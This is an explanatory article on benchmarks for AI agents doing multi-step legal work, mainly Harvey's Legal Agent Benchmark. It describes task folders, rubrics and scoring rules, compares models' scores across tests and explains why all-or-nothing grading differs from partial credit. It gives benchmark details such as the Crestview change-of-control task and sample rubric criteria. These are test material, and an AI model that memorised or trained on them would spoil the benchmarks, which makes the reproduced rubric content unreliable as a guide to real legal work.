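# Legal agent benchmarks: how AI agents are tested on multi-step legal work, and what the scores can and cannot show

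## What is a legal agent benchmark, and why were earlier tests not enough?

A legal agent benchmark is a test in which an AI system receives a lawyer's assignment and a folder of files, works through them in many steps, and hands in finished documents for grading. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that people can compare systems with each other and over time. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026, with more than 1,200 tasks across 24 areas of legal practice. Earlier legal tests mostly asked one question or gave one instruction, then graded one reply.

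An everyday assignment shows the difference. Suppose a law firm acts for a company that plans to buy a smaller software business. A partner asks an associate, a more junior lawyer, to go through the software business's contracts, find any that the other side can end or renegotiate once the business has a new owner, and draft a memo for the deal team. The folder she receives holds customer agreements, a lease, a loan, some licences and many irrelevant documents. As she reads and takes notes, she notices that the loan defines a change of owner differently from the lease, and she goes back to two contracts she had already finished. She then drafts, corrects and sends the memo. Lawyers call one piece of work for a client, together with its files, a matter. The memo is the deliverable, the finished document that she must hand in.

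A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that can answer questions and draft documents. On its own, it returns a reply to a prompt. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as file reading, search and code, until it decides that the task is done. The harness is the software around the model, meaning its instructions, tools, memory handling and stopping rules. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies planning, memory and tool use as the main additions to the language model. Planning breaks a long assignment into parts, memory keeps the reasoning consistent across a set of contracts, and tools let the agent check a point against a source.

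This affects testing in two ways, both described in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. An agent's score measures the model and the harness together, so the same model can score differently in different software. Mistakes also compound over many steps. If the agent misreads the loan's definition, the error can affect everything it writes afterwards.

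Grading a memo is harder than marking a quiz because two good memos may have almost no sentences in common. Benchmark makers therefore write a rubric for each task, which is a list of pass-or-fail requirements called criteria. For the contract review, one criterion might be that the memo identifies the landlord's right to end the lease, and another that it gives the correct notice period. Lawyers could check each criterion by hand, but Anthropic describes expert grading as slow and expensive. Most large tests of this kind instead use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a deliverable meets each criterion. LLM judges handle free-form text well, but their verdicts can vary between runs and need checking against human experts.

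### What the earlier tests measured

The associate's first job is to find the right clauses. *CUAD*, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), tests that skill on 510 contracts that companies had filed with the US securities regulator. Law students with 70 to 100 hours of training marked 13,101 clauses, and experienced lawyers checked their work. The clauses fall into 41 categories, such as the governing law, the renewal term, and whether a party needs consent before it transfers the contract to someone else. A model must highlight the passages that belong to each category. On average, the passages for any one category make up about 0.25% of a contract.

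Models in 2021 did poorly on this task. When the best one was set to find 80% of the relevant clauses, 44% of the passages it highlighted were correct. When it was set to find 90%, about 18% were correct, so a lawyer would have to read four or five irrelevant passages for every useful one. *ContractEval* (2025) uses the same contracts to test newer language models on finding risky clauses.

Even a perfect score on CUAD would cover only the beginning of the partner's request, which calls for both contract analysis and counselling. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish contract analysis, which is finding clauses and establishing what they provide, from counselling, in which a lawyer explains what a clause means for the client's business and advises on a solution. CUAD tests only contract analysis, the lower level of the work.

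*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) moved from finding clauses to reasoning about them. Its 162 tasks draw on 36 data collections, and legal professionals designed many of the tasks by hand. The task categories follow a scheme that American legal scholars use to describe legal reasoning: spot the issue, recall the rule, apply the rule to the facts, and reach a conclusion. Two further categories cover interpreting texts and analyzing legal argument.

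The questions are short. In one task, the model reads a clause that lets a party enter an information system and retrieve all the data on it, then answers yes or no to whether the clause gives a right to audit. Of the 162 tasks, 112 are two-way choices like this one, 35 are multiple-choice, and only seven ask for open-ended text. Guha and colleagues took 38 tasks from CUAD, but changed them so that the model judges one clause at a time instead of searching a long contract for it. By the count in *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of language models, LegalBench contains 89,485 questions, two-thirds on interpretation.

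Guha and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their tasks. When they began, most models could take in only a few pages of text, so they left out longer documents. Every question has one objectively correct answer, which excludes points on which competent lawyers disagree. Each task also tests one type of reasoning separately, whereas in an exam answer or the associate's memo, each step builds on the previous one, and a wrong rule at the start undermines the conclusion.

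LegalBench also now does little to distinguish models. On the *LegalBench* leaderboard maintained by Vals AI, a model-testing company, Claude Fable 5 ranked first on 1 October 2026 with 88.56%, and the top 38 models were within four and a half points of one another. GPT-5, released in August 2025, still scored 86.02%. A firm choosing between models would learn little from such small differences.

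Law school exams come closer to the way lawyers write. *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,537 questions in English and German on Swiss, European and international law, drawn from 340 exams in 116 courses at the University of Zurich. For the 2,841 questions that ask for a written answer, three LLM judges mark each response against the professor's model answer, and the lowest mark counts. To test whether this panel could stand in for lawyers, Fan and colleagues had three legal experts mark the same 50 answers. They compared the panel with each expert in turn, using the average of the other two experts' marks as the reference. The panel's mark was closer to that average than the expert's on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers. The experts' marks differed from one another by about two points on a ten-point scale.

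GPT-5 led on the written questions with 70.2 out of 100, and GPT-5.2 led on multiple-choice questions with 16 options, with 52.5%. Both models are now well behind the best available, but a smaller experiment in the same paper is still useful. Fan and colleagues took 385 multiple-choice questions and changed only the number of options. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6% with four options to 35.6% with 32, so the test's format cut its score almost in half even though its legal knowledge was the same.

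Even so, an exam question supplies the relevant facts, so the test-taker doesn't have to find them in a set of documents. Harvey tried to test something closer to paid legal work. For *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024), its lawyers built tasks from time entries, the records lawyers keep of what they did for a client and for how long. Each task consists of a prompt, usually with documents attached. In one, the model receives five trial exhibits and must write a chronology of events and point out conflicts and gaps in the evidence. The rubric awards weighted points for what the answer should contain and deducts points for faults such as invented facts. Harvey presents the score as the percentage of a lawyer-quality work product that the model completes.

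BigLaw Bench used real assignments, documents and expert rubrics two years before LAB, but its core tasks excluded anything that needed several stages or an agent. Harvey acknowledged in 2024 that the collection favoured tasks that models of the day could do or should be able to do. According to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), scores rose from about 60% for the generation of GPT-4o to about 90% for the generation of GPT-5, which left little room for later models to show improvement.

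### One model, two scores

On 23 April 2026, Harvey's *GPT-5.5* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 91.7% on BigLaw Bench, one of the highest scores on that test and up from 91.0% for GPT-5.4. Two weeks later, Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB). *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) said that LegalBench, CUAD, LEXam and Harvey's own BigLaw Bench had all graded "short-horizon reasoning". LAB instead gives the agent a client matter to search and requires finished work product, and it counts a task as complete only if every criterion passes. The first scores, published on 26 May in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), showed that GPT-5.5 completed 2.1% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7, the best model tested, completed 7.1%.

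The gap also appears in models other than GPT-5.5. Harvey published the same pair of scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June (Harvey, 2026) and for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July (Harvey, 2026).

| Model | LegalBench, run by Vals AI (October 2026) | BigLaw Bench, run by Harvey (April to July 2026) | LAB tasks completed, run by Harvey (May to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5% | 91.7% | 2.1% |
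| Claude Fable 5 | 88.6% | 93.4% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.0% | 92.7% | 2.5% |

These models score about two points apart on the two older tests, but on LAB, Claude Fable 5 completed more than five times as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol. LAB therefore reveals a difference between models that is barely visible on the older tests. Harvey wrote and ran both BigLaw Bench and LAB, and it sells products that run on these models, so an outside run is useful. Mercor, which Harvey lists among LAB's contributors, has its own leaderboard, *Harvey LAB*, where Claude Fable 5 scores 14.4%, GPT-5.5 scores 4.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 2.7%. The scores are again very low and the order is much the same, although the tasks and rubrics are still Harvey's.

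The scores on BigLaw Bench and LAB do not establish that models handle short legal questions well and long assignments poorly, because the two benchmarks differ in at least two ways. LAB's assignments are longer and require the agent to find the relevant documents. LAB also gives a memo that misses one requirement out of fifty the same score as a blank page, while BigLaw Bench gives partial credit.

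There is some evidence on how much the scoring rule affects scores. Harvey reported that GPT-5.5 earned a perfect score on 43% of BigLaw Bench tasks. If Harvey had counted only perfect answers, which is roughly LAB's rule, the model would have scored 43% instead of 91.7% for the same work. The effect also appears within LAB. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, a run of 30 October 2026 on test tasks that Harvey keeps private, the leading agent, Gemini 4 Argon, produced a single set of documents that met 96.30% of individual criteria but completed 27.08% of tasks.

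That still leaves a large gap between 43% and 2.1%. Longer assignments may account for much of it, since an agent that overlooks a file cannot report what is in it. But the tasks also cover different subjects, and a longer rubric gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. To separate these causes, someone would have to give one model the same contract review twice, once with the relevant clauses in the prompt and once with the whole folder to search, and grade both memos under the same rule. Harvey's two runs were not designed to do this.

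So a score of 91.7% does not mean that GPT-5.5 can do nine-tenths of an associate's job, nor does 2.1% mean that its memos are worthless. A memo that fails on one criterion may need five minutes of correction, or it may have missed the one contract that would stop the deal, and the headline score is the same in both cases. Grupen and colleagues still intend LAB to help firms decide which parts of a workflow they can hand to agents and where a lawyer's review matters most.

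## What is an agent given, and what must it produce?

Every LAB task consists of a short instruction, a folder of matter files, one or more deliverables, and a rubric that the agent does not see. Harvey wrote the instructions in the style of a partner's request to an associate. They average about fifty words and state what the partner needs, with little detail about the form or content of the finished document. Grupen and colleagues call the folder a closed universe, meaning that it holds all the material the agent has for the job. It includes emails and firm templates, but also irrelevant files, so the agent has to work out which files matter.

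Geng and Liu (2026), in *Parthenon Law*, ran agents on all 1,251 tasks in the public set and counted a median of seven source files per task folder. The median rubric has 57 criteria, and the rubrics range from 23 to 194.

The agent normally cannot look beyond the folder. Vals AI runs LAB with internet access disabled, so an agent cannot look up a statute or check whether a later court has overruled a case. If the files do not contain the relevant law, the agent must rely on what the model learned in training. LAB therefore tests work on a given set of documents much more than legal research. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests that research by requiring an agent to find and check US legal authority itself.

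### The tools and the finished file

In Harvey's own harness, the agent has six tools. Read File opens a document, Write File creates one and Edit File changes one. Glob finds files by name, and Grep searches their text for a word or phrase. Bash runs commands and short programs, which the agent can use to add up figures or build a table. The harness also supplies three skills, which are packaged instructions and scripts for working with Word, Excel and PowerPoint files.

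Vals AI found that Bash and Read File made up 93% of all tool calls, while Grep made up 0.3%. The main reason is that most legal documents are Word files, which are not plain text, so Grep cannot search them reliably. To find every mention of a change of control, an agent must open the contracts one by one or first write a script that converts them to text.

None of the six tools lets a LAB agent ask the partner a question, so the agent has to interpret a vague request on its own. An associate could ask which contracts worried the client most, or whether the board would read the memo.

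When Grupen and colleagues examined the records of agents' runs in May 2026, they found that agents commonly read the files first, then ran some analysis in code, then wrote a draft. In a smaller share of runs, the agents also checked and revised the draft. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 averaged about 64 turns and 17 minutes per task, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged about 161 turns and 23 minutes.

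For those runs, Artificial Analysis gave each model a simple tool for running code instead of Harvey's tools and skills, because it wanted to measure how the model performed with as little help as possible.

The agent must save its work as a file, usually under a name specified in the instruction. Harvey ties each criterion to a particular file, so a finding that appears only in the agent's closing message earns no credit. Harvey's harness accepts a close match to the specified file name, but Artificial Analysis requires the exact name. Vals AI had to adjust the file tools so that documents saved through certain folder shortcuts would reach the judges. Without such fixes, an agent could write a good memo and still fail because of a file-handling problem.

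### The Crestview assignment

Harvey's published example is a fuller version of the associate's contract review. It concerns the proposed purchase of a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions, in a $458 million, 100% equity transaction. An independent website that displays the public tasks has the full instruction and file list under the title *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*. The instruction is one 24-word sentence. The agent must review the contracts in the data room (the documents a seller opens to a buyer's lawyers), together with an internal memo, for change-of-control and assignment provisions. It must then write "a comprehensive deal team report" and save it as a Word file named coc-analysis-report.docx.

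An assignment clause restricts a party from transferring the contract to someone else. If a buyer purchases a company's shares, the company remains the party to its contracts, so a plain assignment clause often does not apply. A change-of-control clause covers the change of owner, and may let the other side end the contract, demand early repayment or require its consent. An agent that reported every assignment clause as a problem would raise false alarms, and one that searched only for the word "assignment" would miss real problems.

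The folder contains 19 Word files. Two are memos about the deal, although the instruction mentions only one internal memo. One is an excerpt from a 10-K, the annual report that US public companies file, and one is a deferred compensation plan. The other 15 have names that suggest contracts, including two credit agreements with different lenders, a lease, an employment agreement and a manufacturing agreement. Apex, Meridian, NovaBridge and Pinnacle each appear in the names of two files. According to Grupen and colleagues, the data room has eight material contracts, so the agent cannot identify them by file name and has to read the documents.

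Harvey planted nine legal issues in these files and split each into four to nine criteria, for 57 in total. The criteria cover the underlying facts, the severity of the risk, the amount of money at stake and what the deal team should do.

Some criteria only require the agent to find a clause and report its effect. For example, the report must identify that a licence with Pinnacle changes from exclusive to non-exclusive after a change of control. To do this, the agent has to open the right one of the two Pinnacle files. The change matters to a buyer because competitors could then license the same rights, and the price may assume that they can't.

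Other criteria require the agent to connect several documents. The agreements define a change of control inconsistently, and the report must reconcile the definitions. Suppose one contract counts any sale of more than half the shares, while another counts only a sale to a competitor. The same purchase could trigger the first clause but not the second, and the agent would need facts about the buyer from elsewhere in the folder to determine whether it did. The report must also put the consents and waivers the buyer needs into a single timeline, so the agent has to collect the deadlines from each contract.

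One criterion also requires the agent to calculate the aggregate financial exposure, the total amount at risk across all the contracts. The agent must find every relevant contract, work out the amount for each and add up the amounts correctly. If it overlooks a contract, it may fail both the criteria for that issue and the criterion for the total.

The 24-word instruction does not mention a total, a timeline or severity ratings. Grupen and colleagues describe a fuller request, in which the partner also wants an assessment of the risk to the deal, next steps and a draft suitable for the board. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* displays the task with the same short instruction as the independent website. An agent must therefore infer from the deal memos, or from its knowledge of how deal teams work, that the report needs these parts. Partners expect associates to know such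 things, but an agent can fail a criterion by guessing wrongly what the reader wanted as well as by misreading the contracts.

### How other tasks compare

Crestview's rubric is the median length, but its folder is larger than most. The table shows five other tasks. The first comes from *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), which uses 20 LAB tasks to study how rubrics might be written automatically. The other four come from Geng and Liu.

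| Assignment | Files | What the agent hands in | One thing the rubric checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review a vendor before a purchase | 8 | Due diligence memo for the procurement committee | The executive summary gives the total contract value of $43.2 million |
| Plan a merger filing with US antitrust authorities | 11 | Strategy memo and risk memo | The relevant thresholds for market concentration |
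| Extract the covenants from loan documents | 7 | Memo | The formula for EBITDA, a measure of earnings |
| Assess a decision on transfers of personal data out of the EU | 28 | Impact memo | A specific exception in Article 49 of the EU's data protection law |
| Draft the partnership agreement for an investment fund | 8 | Draft agreement and memo on the issues | The formulas for dividing profits |

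The rubrics are specific. One of the vendor task's 73 criteria requires the right figure to appear in the executive summary, so an agent that put it only on page six would fail that criterion if the judge applied it literally.

The assignments also vary in kind. Harbor, a software framework for running tests of agents, publishes a list of LAB's tasks. In 40 of the 100 task names it shows, the word "draft" comes right after the practice area. These assignments include drafting a motion to reopen deportation proceedings and a charitable trust agreement. Most of the other names refer to finding problems in a document, extracting terms or facts, or comparing one document with another. One assignment is to check a law firm's invoice against its fee arrangement.

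### Who wrote the tasks?

Harvey started with real client matters that practising lawyers had handled in each practice area, and broke them into the pieces of work that an associate would normally receive. But a firm cannot publish a client's contracts, and making up a folder of files by hand for each of 1,250 tasks would take a great deal of work. Grupen and colleagues credit Julio Pereyra, who led the task design, with developing a "document and scenario generation pipeline" that helped to scale up task creation. Seven of the 100 task names on Harbor's listing end in a label such as "scenario-02", which suggests that Harvey made several versions of the same assignment with different facts, possibly using this pipeline.

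Harvey has not described that pipeline in detail, but it has described the one behind a later set of 250 tasks, released in August 2026. These tasks involve searching the records of an imaginary law firm, Calderwood & Harkness. According to *LAB: Law Firm Knowledge* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026), each of the firm's 266 matters began as a specification of about 1,000 tokens, or several hundred words. It gave the client, the general shape of the project and the facts a task would depend on, such as a two-year non-compete clause. Software then turned each specification into a folder of 10 to 200 documents and recorded which document contained which fact. It produced 9,288 files in total.

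This method makes checking easier because a reviewer can confirm the right answer from one page of facts instead of reading a hundred documents. But the software may add a sentence that contradicts the specification, and a reviewer who reads only the specification will not see it. The original LAB may have used the same method, but Grupen and colleagues do not say so.

Accounts of who wrote the rubrics differ slightly. Grupen and colleagues called the criteria "expert-written" at the launch and the rubrics "expert-curated" three weeks later, when they reported scores on private tasks. Mercor says practising attorneys wrote them, and Karkehabadi and colleagues call them "hand-authored". None of these accounts gives the number of lawyers, the hours they spent or the share of rubrics that a second lawyer checked. At five minutes per criterion, writing 75,000 criteria would take 6,250 hours,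 or about three years of full-time work for one person. A team of lawyers could do that, so the size of the benchmark does not show who wrote the rubrics.

"Curated" could also describe lawyers who edited or selected criteria that a model had drafted. Karkehabadi and colleagues tested how well a model could write criteria without lawyers. Their system read the instruction and documents for four LAB tasks and proposed a large pool of criteria, which covered 87.6% of those in the real rubrics. When it had to choose its best 60 without seeing the real rubrics, the share fell to 34.9%. A model decided whether two criteria matched, and no lawyer checked its decisions, so the figures are approximate. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that listing plausible requirements is easier than judging which ones matter, and that much of a rubric's value lies in that judgement.

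Some mistakes got through. In 2026 Harvey revised the private tasks that outside testers use, and Vals AI reports that Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to satisfy and replaced a source document that did not match its task. Under LAB's all-or-nothing rule, no agent could have scored 100% on the earlier version, and up to 17 of the 120 private tasks may have been impossible to pass.

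Harvey, a company with products to sell, also chose what LAB rewards. LawNext, a legal technology news site, pointed out at the launch that Harvey's team had decided what good legal work looks like, in consultation with its research partners, but added that this did not make the benchmark unreliable. Publishing the tasks and rubrics helps because anyone can read them and object. LawNext also cited a sceptic, Houfu Ang, who argues that companies' open-source legal projects rarely attract lasting contributions from outside. LAB has had at least one outside contribution, from Vals AI, which found that LLM judges could not see the insertions and deletions in marked-up contracts. Harvey accepted its fix into the public code.

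### Size, coverage and the contracting tasks

Harvey launched LAB with about 75,000 criteria, or roughly 60 per task. Its 24 practice areas include mergers, banking, tax, immigration, insurance and white-collar defence. Harvey describes them as a representative selection of work at large firms, which have hundreds of distinct practices, and says that many kinds of task within these areas are still missing.

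Harvey also built a private set of 120 tasks, five for each practice area, to mirror the public one. Both Vals AI and Artificial Analysis use it for their rankings. The public files include the rubrics, so a developer could train a model on the answers, and a high score on the public tasks might then reflect memory more than skill. The private set avoids that problem but is much smaller. With five tasks per area, one more success raises an agent's score for that area by 20 percentage points.

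In June 2026 Harvey added 500 tasks on contracts that companies' own legal departments negotiate. Mercor later counted 1,749 public tasks and more than 100,000 criteria in LAB. That count covers the 24 practice areas and in-house contracting, so it appears to leave out the 250 tasks set in the imaginary law firm.

The contracting tasks have the same four parts, but the folder holds documents from an unfinished negotiation. In *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) give the example of a services agreement that the other side has returned as a redline, a version that shows every proposed insertion and deletion. The agent also has the two earlier redlines, emails that record what each side has conceded, and a playbook, the company's rules on which terms its staff may accept and which need senior approval.

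The agent must sort the edits into four groups. It should accept terms on which the two sides now agree, such as the general cap on indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses). It should keep negotiating where the playbook gives it room, as with the credits the supplier pays when its service falls short. It should reject new demands that are clearly unacceptable, such as a right to end the contract after a single bad month. It should escalate to a human any dispute beyond its authority, such as the other side's request for Delaware law and arbitration in Wilmington.

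The agent then hands in a new redline for the other side and an internal list of which issues are closed, which are open and which need a decision from someone senior. Confusing the two documents could harm the company, since a note about its fallback position belongs only in the internal list.

Unlike Crestview, these negotiation tasks test whether the agent recognises when to leave a clause alone or stop and ask. In Crestview, the agent must find every problem and recommend a response, but a lawyer reads the report before anyone acts on it. Each negotiation task still covers only one round. The other side's edits are fixed in advance, so the agent never learns how its counterpart would have answered. Harvey lists negotiation against a live opponent as future work.

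## What do other benchmarks of legal agents test?

LAB tests work on a closed folder of documents, but in an ordinary week the associate in the contract review also looks up the law, marks up drafts that another lawyer will mark up again, and questions clients who have not told her everything. Five other benchmarks cover parts of this additional work.

### Finding the law

An agent in LAB must recall any statute it needs from memory, whereas *Legal Research Bench* gives the agent the facts and requires it to find the law. One public sample concerns a Virginia company that hauls refrigerated freight. The company chose two trailers from a manufacturer, and a financing firm bought them and leased them to the company for 60 months. Four months after delivery, the compressors in both trailers failed. The manufacturer agreed to repair them under its warranty but filed for bankruptcy two months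 later. The lease makes the monthly payments "absolute and unconditional", but the company has stopped paying. The agent must advise whether the company may stop paying and whether the financing firm is responsible for the defects.

The answer depends on whether the lease is a "finance lease", in which the lessor essentially provides only the money. Virginia has special rules for these leases, but the term does not appear in the question, so the agent has to find the rules and check each part of the definition against the facts. In one answer that Vals AI published, the agent advised the company to keep paying. It reasoned that the promise to pay became irrevocable when the company accepted the trailers, that the financing firm gave no warranty, and that the company's only real claim was against the bankrupt manufacturer.

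The agent has four research tools: a search of CourtListener (an online database of court decisions), a general web search, a tool that opens web pages, and one that pulls passages out of pages already opened. A fifth tool submits the answer. The time limit is three hours. On average, models use the web search 26 times per question and the case search 11 times.

Practising lawyers wrote and reviewed all 413 questions, along with a reference answer and a rubric for each. Five questions are public, and Vals AI licenses 200 to outside parties. It keeps the other 208 private and uses only those for published scores. The rubrics average about nine criteria, against a median of 57 in LAB, because the lawyers included only points that a correct answer must contain. GPT-5.4 grades the answers.

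As in LAB, an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. Vals AI also reports a weighted pass rate, which gives partial credit according to the importance of each criterion. On 17 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led by about six points, with 115 of the 208 questions correct (55.29%) and a weighted pass rate of 90.58%. By October, the top scores were tied at about 55.3%.

Vals AI uses the strict rule because a partly correct answer can seem sound but leave out a critical point. In the trailer question, for example, an answer could explain the warranties correctly and still tell the company that it may withhold payment, even though doing so would put the company in default.

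These scores are much higher than LAB's, but the rubrics are also much shorter, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that research is easier than document work. The results for individual areas of law are also based on few questions. Only 11 questions concern immigration, so one more correct answer raises a model's immigration score by nine points.

Longer research did not reliably produce better answers. Claude Fable 5 made about 40 tool calls per question, at a cost of $9.79, and answered 49.52% of questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol made about 173 per question, at a cost of $21.61, and answered 48.08% correctly. Agents have the most trouble when courts or statutes conflict, and extra searching may not help with that.

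### Measuring progress along the way

An all-or-nothing score does not reflect the steps an agent got right before it failed. *LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures both how far an agent gets and whether it reaches the right answer.

LegalAgentBench has 300 tasks on Chinese law. The agent works with 17 collections of data. Fourteen are tables of facts about companies, courts, law firms and cases, and three are searchable libraries of legal knowledge, statutes and guiding cases. The agent has 37 tools, most of which look up one kind of record from one kind of input, such as a company's details from its name.

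One task asks for the total amount at stake in cases where a court has restricted a company's spending, a measure that Chinese courts use against debtors who have not paid. The task identifies the company only by its 18-character registration code. The correct chain of tool calls is:

1. `get_company_register_name` takes the code and returns the company's name.
2. `get_restriction_case_company_list` takes the name and returns the amounts in four cases: 686,550, 385,353, 17,875 and 2,456,446 yuan.
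3. `get_sum` adds them up to 3,546,224 yuan.
4. `finish` returns the answer.

The agent has to work out this order itself. The second tool accepts a company name but not a code, so the agent cannot start with it.

To build such tasks, Li and colleagues first mapped which tools could use other tools' results, chose chains of one to five steps, and ran each chain to obtain the answer. GPT-4 then reworded the questions so that they sounded natural and no longer revealed the steps, and human reviewers checked every task. In another 20 tasks, the agent must look up the parties and the relevant law and write a defence to a lawsuit.

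For each task, Li and colleagues listed keywords that a correct answer should contain. The success rate is the share of these keywords that appear in the agent's answer. The progress rate also counts keywords from the intermediate steps. For example, one task asks which courts are in the same area as the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court. The answer has two keywords, that court and the Shijingshan District People's Court, and the intermediate step has one, the name of the district. An answer that gave the district but only one of the courts would score 1/2 for success and 2/3 for progress.

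The same task also shows a weakness of keyword scoring. One of the two expected courts is already named in the question, so an agent that repeated the question would score 50%. Keywords are also a poor way to grade the written defences, because a defence can contain the right names and statutes and still be badly argued.

Li and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier, so the scores are out of date. GPT-4o did best, with an average success rate of 79.08% when it chose each step after seeing the result of the last. Its success rate fell from 93% on one-step tasks to 61% on five-step tasks. When it had to write a complete plan first and then follow it, its success rate was 47.60%. GLM-4-Plus, a Chinese model, had a lower success rate than GPT-4o but a higher progress rate.

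### Working in a shared office

LAB and LegalAgentBench each give the agent one kind of environment, a folder in LAB and a set of databases in LegalAgentBench. In an office, a lawyer may need facts that are partly in a spreadsheet and partly in a chat thread. In *Introducing APEX-Agents*, Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026) gave this as a reason for a test of agents working across several applications. Their company, Mercor, developed the test with Harvey and Box, which sells online file storage.

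*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes 480 tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The tasks take place in 33 simulated workplaces, according to *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a paper on another company's agents. Some require the agent to answer a question, and others to create or edit a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

Mercor reports Pass@1, the share of tasks that an agent completes on its first attempt, and a mean score, which gives credit for each criterion met. For example, if the correct answer is that two parties are equally liable, an agent that establishes only one party's liability still earns partial credit toward the mean score.

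At the launch in January 2026, the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, had a Pass@1 of 24.0% across the three professions. With up to eight attempts, agents completed about 40% of tasks, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. On the corporate-law tasks alone, the best agent in February had a Pass@1 of 26.6% and a mean score of 54.8%. By autumn, Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with a Pass@1 of 73.4% and a mean score of 88.9%. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were about two percentage points behind on Pass@1.

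Part of that rise may come from changes to the test. In September, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) announced in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that they had revised the task specifications, tools and environments and would no longer give credit for noncommittal answers. The stricter grading would tend to lower scores, while clearer tasks and better tools could raise them.

Mercor also has a stake in the results because it sells training data. The model that led in February came from a company called Applied Compute, which took an existing open model, GLM 4.7, and trained it further on almost 2,000 of Mercor's cases. Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*, presented this as evidence that more expert data improves models' legal work. That may be true, but Mercor supplied both the training cases and the test, so some of the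 gain could come from practice on tasks of a similar style.

Because Mercor published the tasks, rubrics and software, other researchers can run the test. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) tested agents on all 480 tasks with different sets of tools. Agents that could type commands into a Unix shell scored higher than agents that had only specialised application tools, with both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The LLM judge in these runs read the agent's final response as well as the files the agent had changed, whereas in LAB only the files count.

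### Marking up a contract

Harvey's in-house contracting tasks cover one round of a negotiation. In June 2026, the law firm Crosby released a benchmark that follows a deal over four turns. Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026) calls it Multi-turn Negotiation Bench, or Redline, while Crosby's partner, the AI data company micro1, calls it RedlineBench.

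The test simulates three deals in which AgentCo, a young company that sells AI software for personnel departments, negotiates with a much larger customer. In the first deal the customer sends its standard contract, and in the second AgentCo sends its own. The third deal is about ten times larger, and AgentCo's lawyers have been told they must win it. The customer has sent a general services agreement that does not suit software, so the lawyers have to adapt it without making so many changes that the customer walks away.

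Lawyers negotiated these deals against each other and wrote the rubrics during the negotiation, based on the changes they considered most important. Several lawyers worked on each deal independently, so the score depends less on one person's taste. The agent takes over for one turn. It receives the contract as a Word file, a brief on the deal and its own side's playbook, but not the other side's. It then edits the contract with tracked changes, and three LLM judges vote on each criterion.

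GPT-5.5 came first with 50.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 47.3% (from one run, compared with three for the others), Gemini 3.5 Flash with 45.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 with 44.4%. All four models have since had successors. Every model did worst on the opening turn, scoring between 17.9% and 30.3%, compared with 50% to 59% on later turns. On the opening turn the agent has a clean contract and must decide for itself what to change, whereas on later turns the other side's edits show where the disagreements are.

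The opening turn was also where the lawyers agreed most about what mattered, so their personal preferences are unlikely to explain the low scores.

The models also accepted too many of the other side's changes. They met 80% to 99% of the criteria that called for accepting an edit, but only 6% to 50% of those that called for rejecting one. All four models scored above 80% on "deal-closing orientation", the part of the rubric concerned with getting the contract signed, but micro1 attributes this largely to their habit of agreeing. Accepting nearly every change would close a deal quickly, but on poor terms for the client.

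micro1 also compared the edits themselves with the lawyers' edits, without any LLM judge. The lawyers' average edit was 101 characters long, and the models' averages ranged from 318 to 518. Lawyers tended to change a few words in several places, while models often replaced large parts of a paragraph, which gives the other side more text to check. GPT-5.5 had the best rubric score but relied most on these large replacements, so the two measures capture different things.

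RedlineBench covers only three deals, all involving the same fictional seller and the same kind of contract. From the second turn on, the agent works from a contract that lawyers have marked up, so its own earlier concessions don't carry over. *ContractScrub* tests a later stage, the final proofreading of a contract for misused defined terms and wrong cross-references. Only one model found more than 60% of the errors on average.

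### Questioning a client

The tests described so far supply the facts in writing. A new client often tells a lawyer only part of the story and misunderstands the law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can get the necessary facts out of such a client and then give sound advice.

The benchmark draws on 461 published court decisions, 264 from China and 197 from the United States. Twenty-five legal experts wrote two versions of the facts in each case, one stating in everyday language what the client believes and the other stating what the court found. The two versions conflict on more than two-thirds of the 5,532 facts. A language model plays the client and is given only the client's version. The model under test can only ask the client a question or submit a legal memo, and the consultation ends after ten turns. The model under test has no documents or search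 tools, so any law in the memo comes from its training.

Each case runs four times with the same facts but a client who behaves differently. The cooperative client volunteers information, the dependent one defers to the lawyer, the withdrawn one gives short, evasive answers, and the adversarial one challenges the lawyer's advice. LLM judges then compare the conversation and the memo with both versions of the facts.

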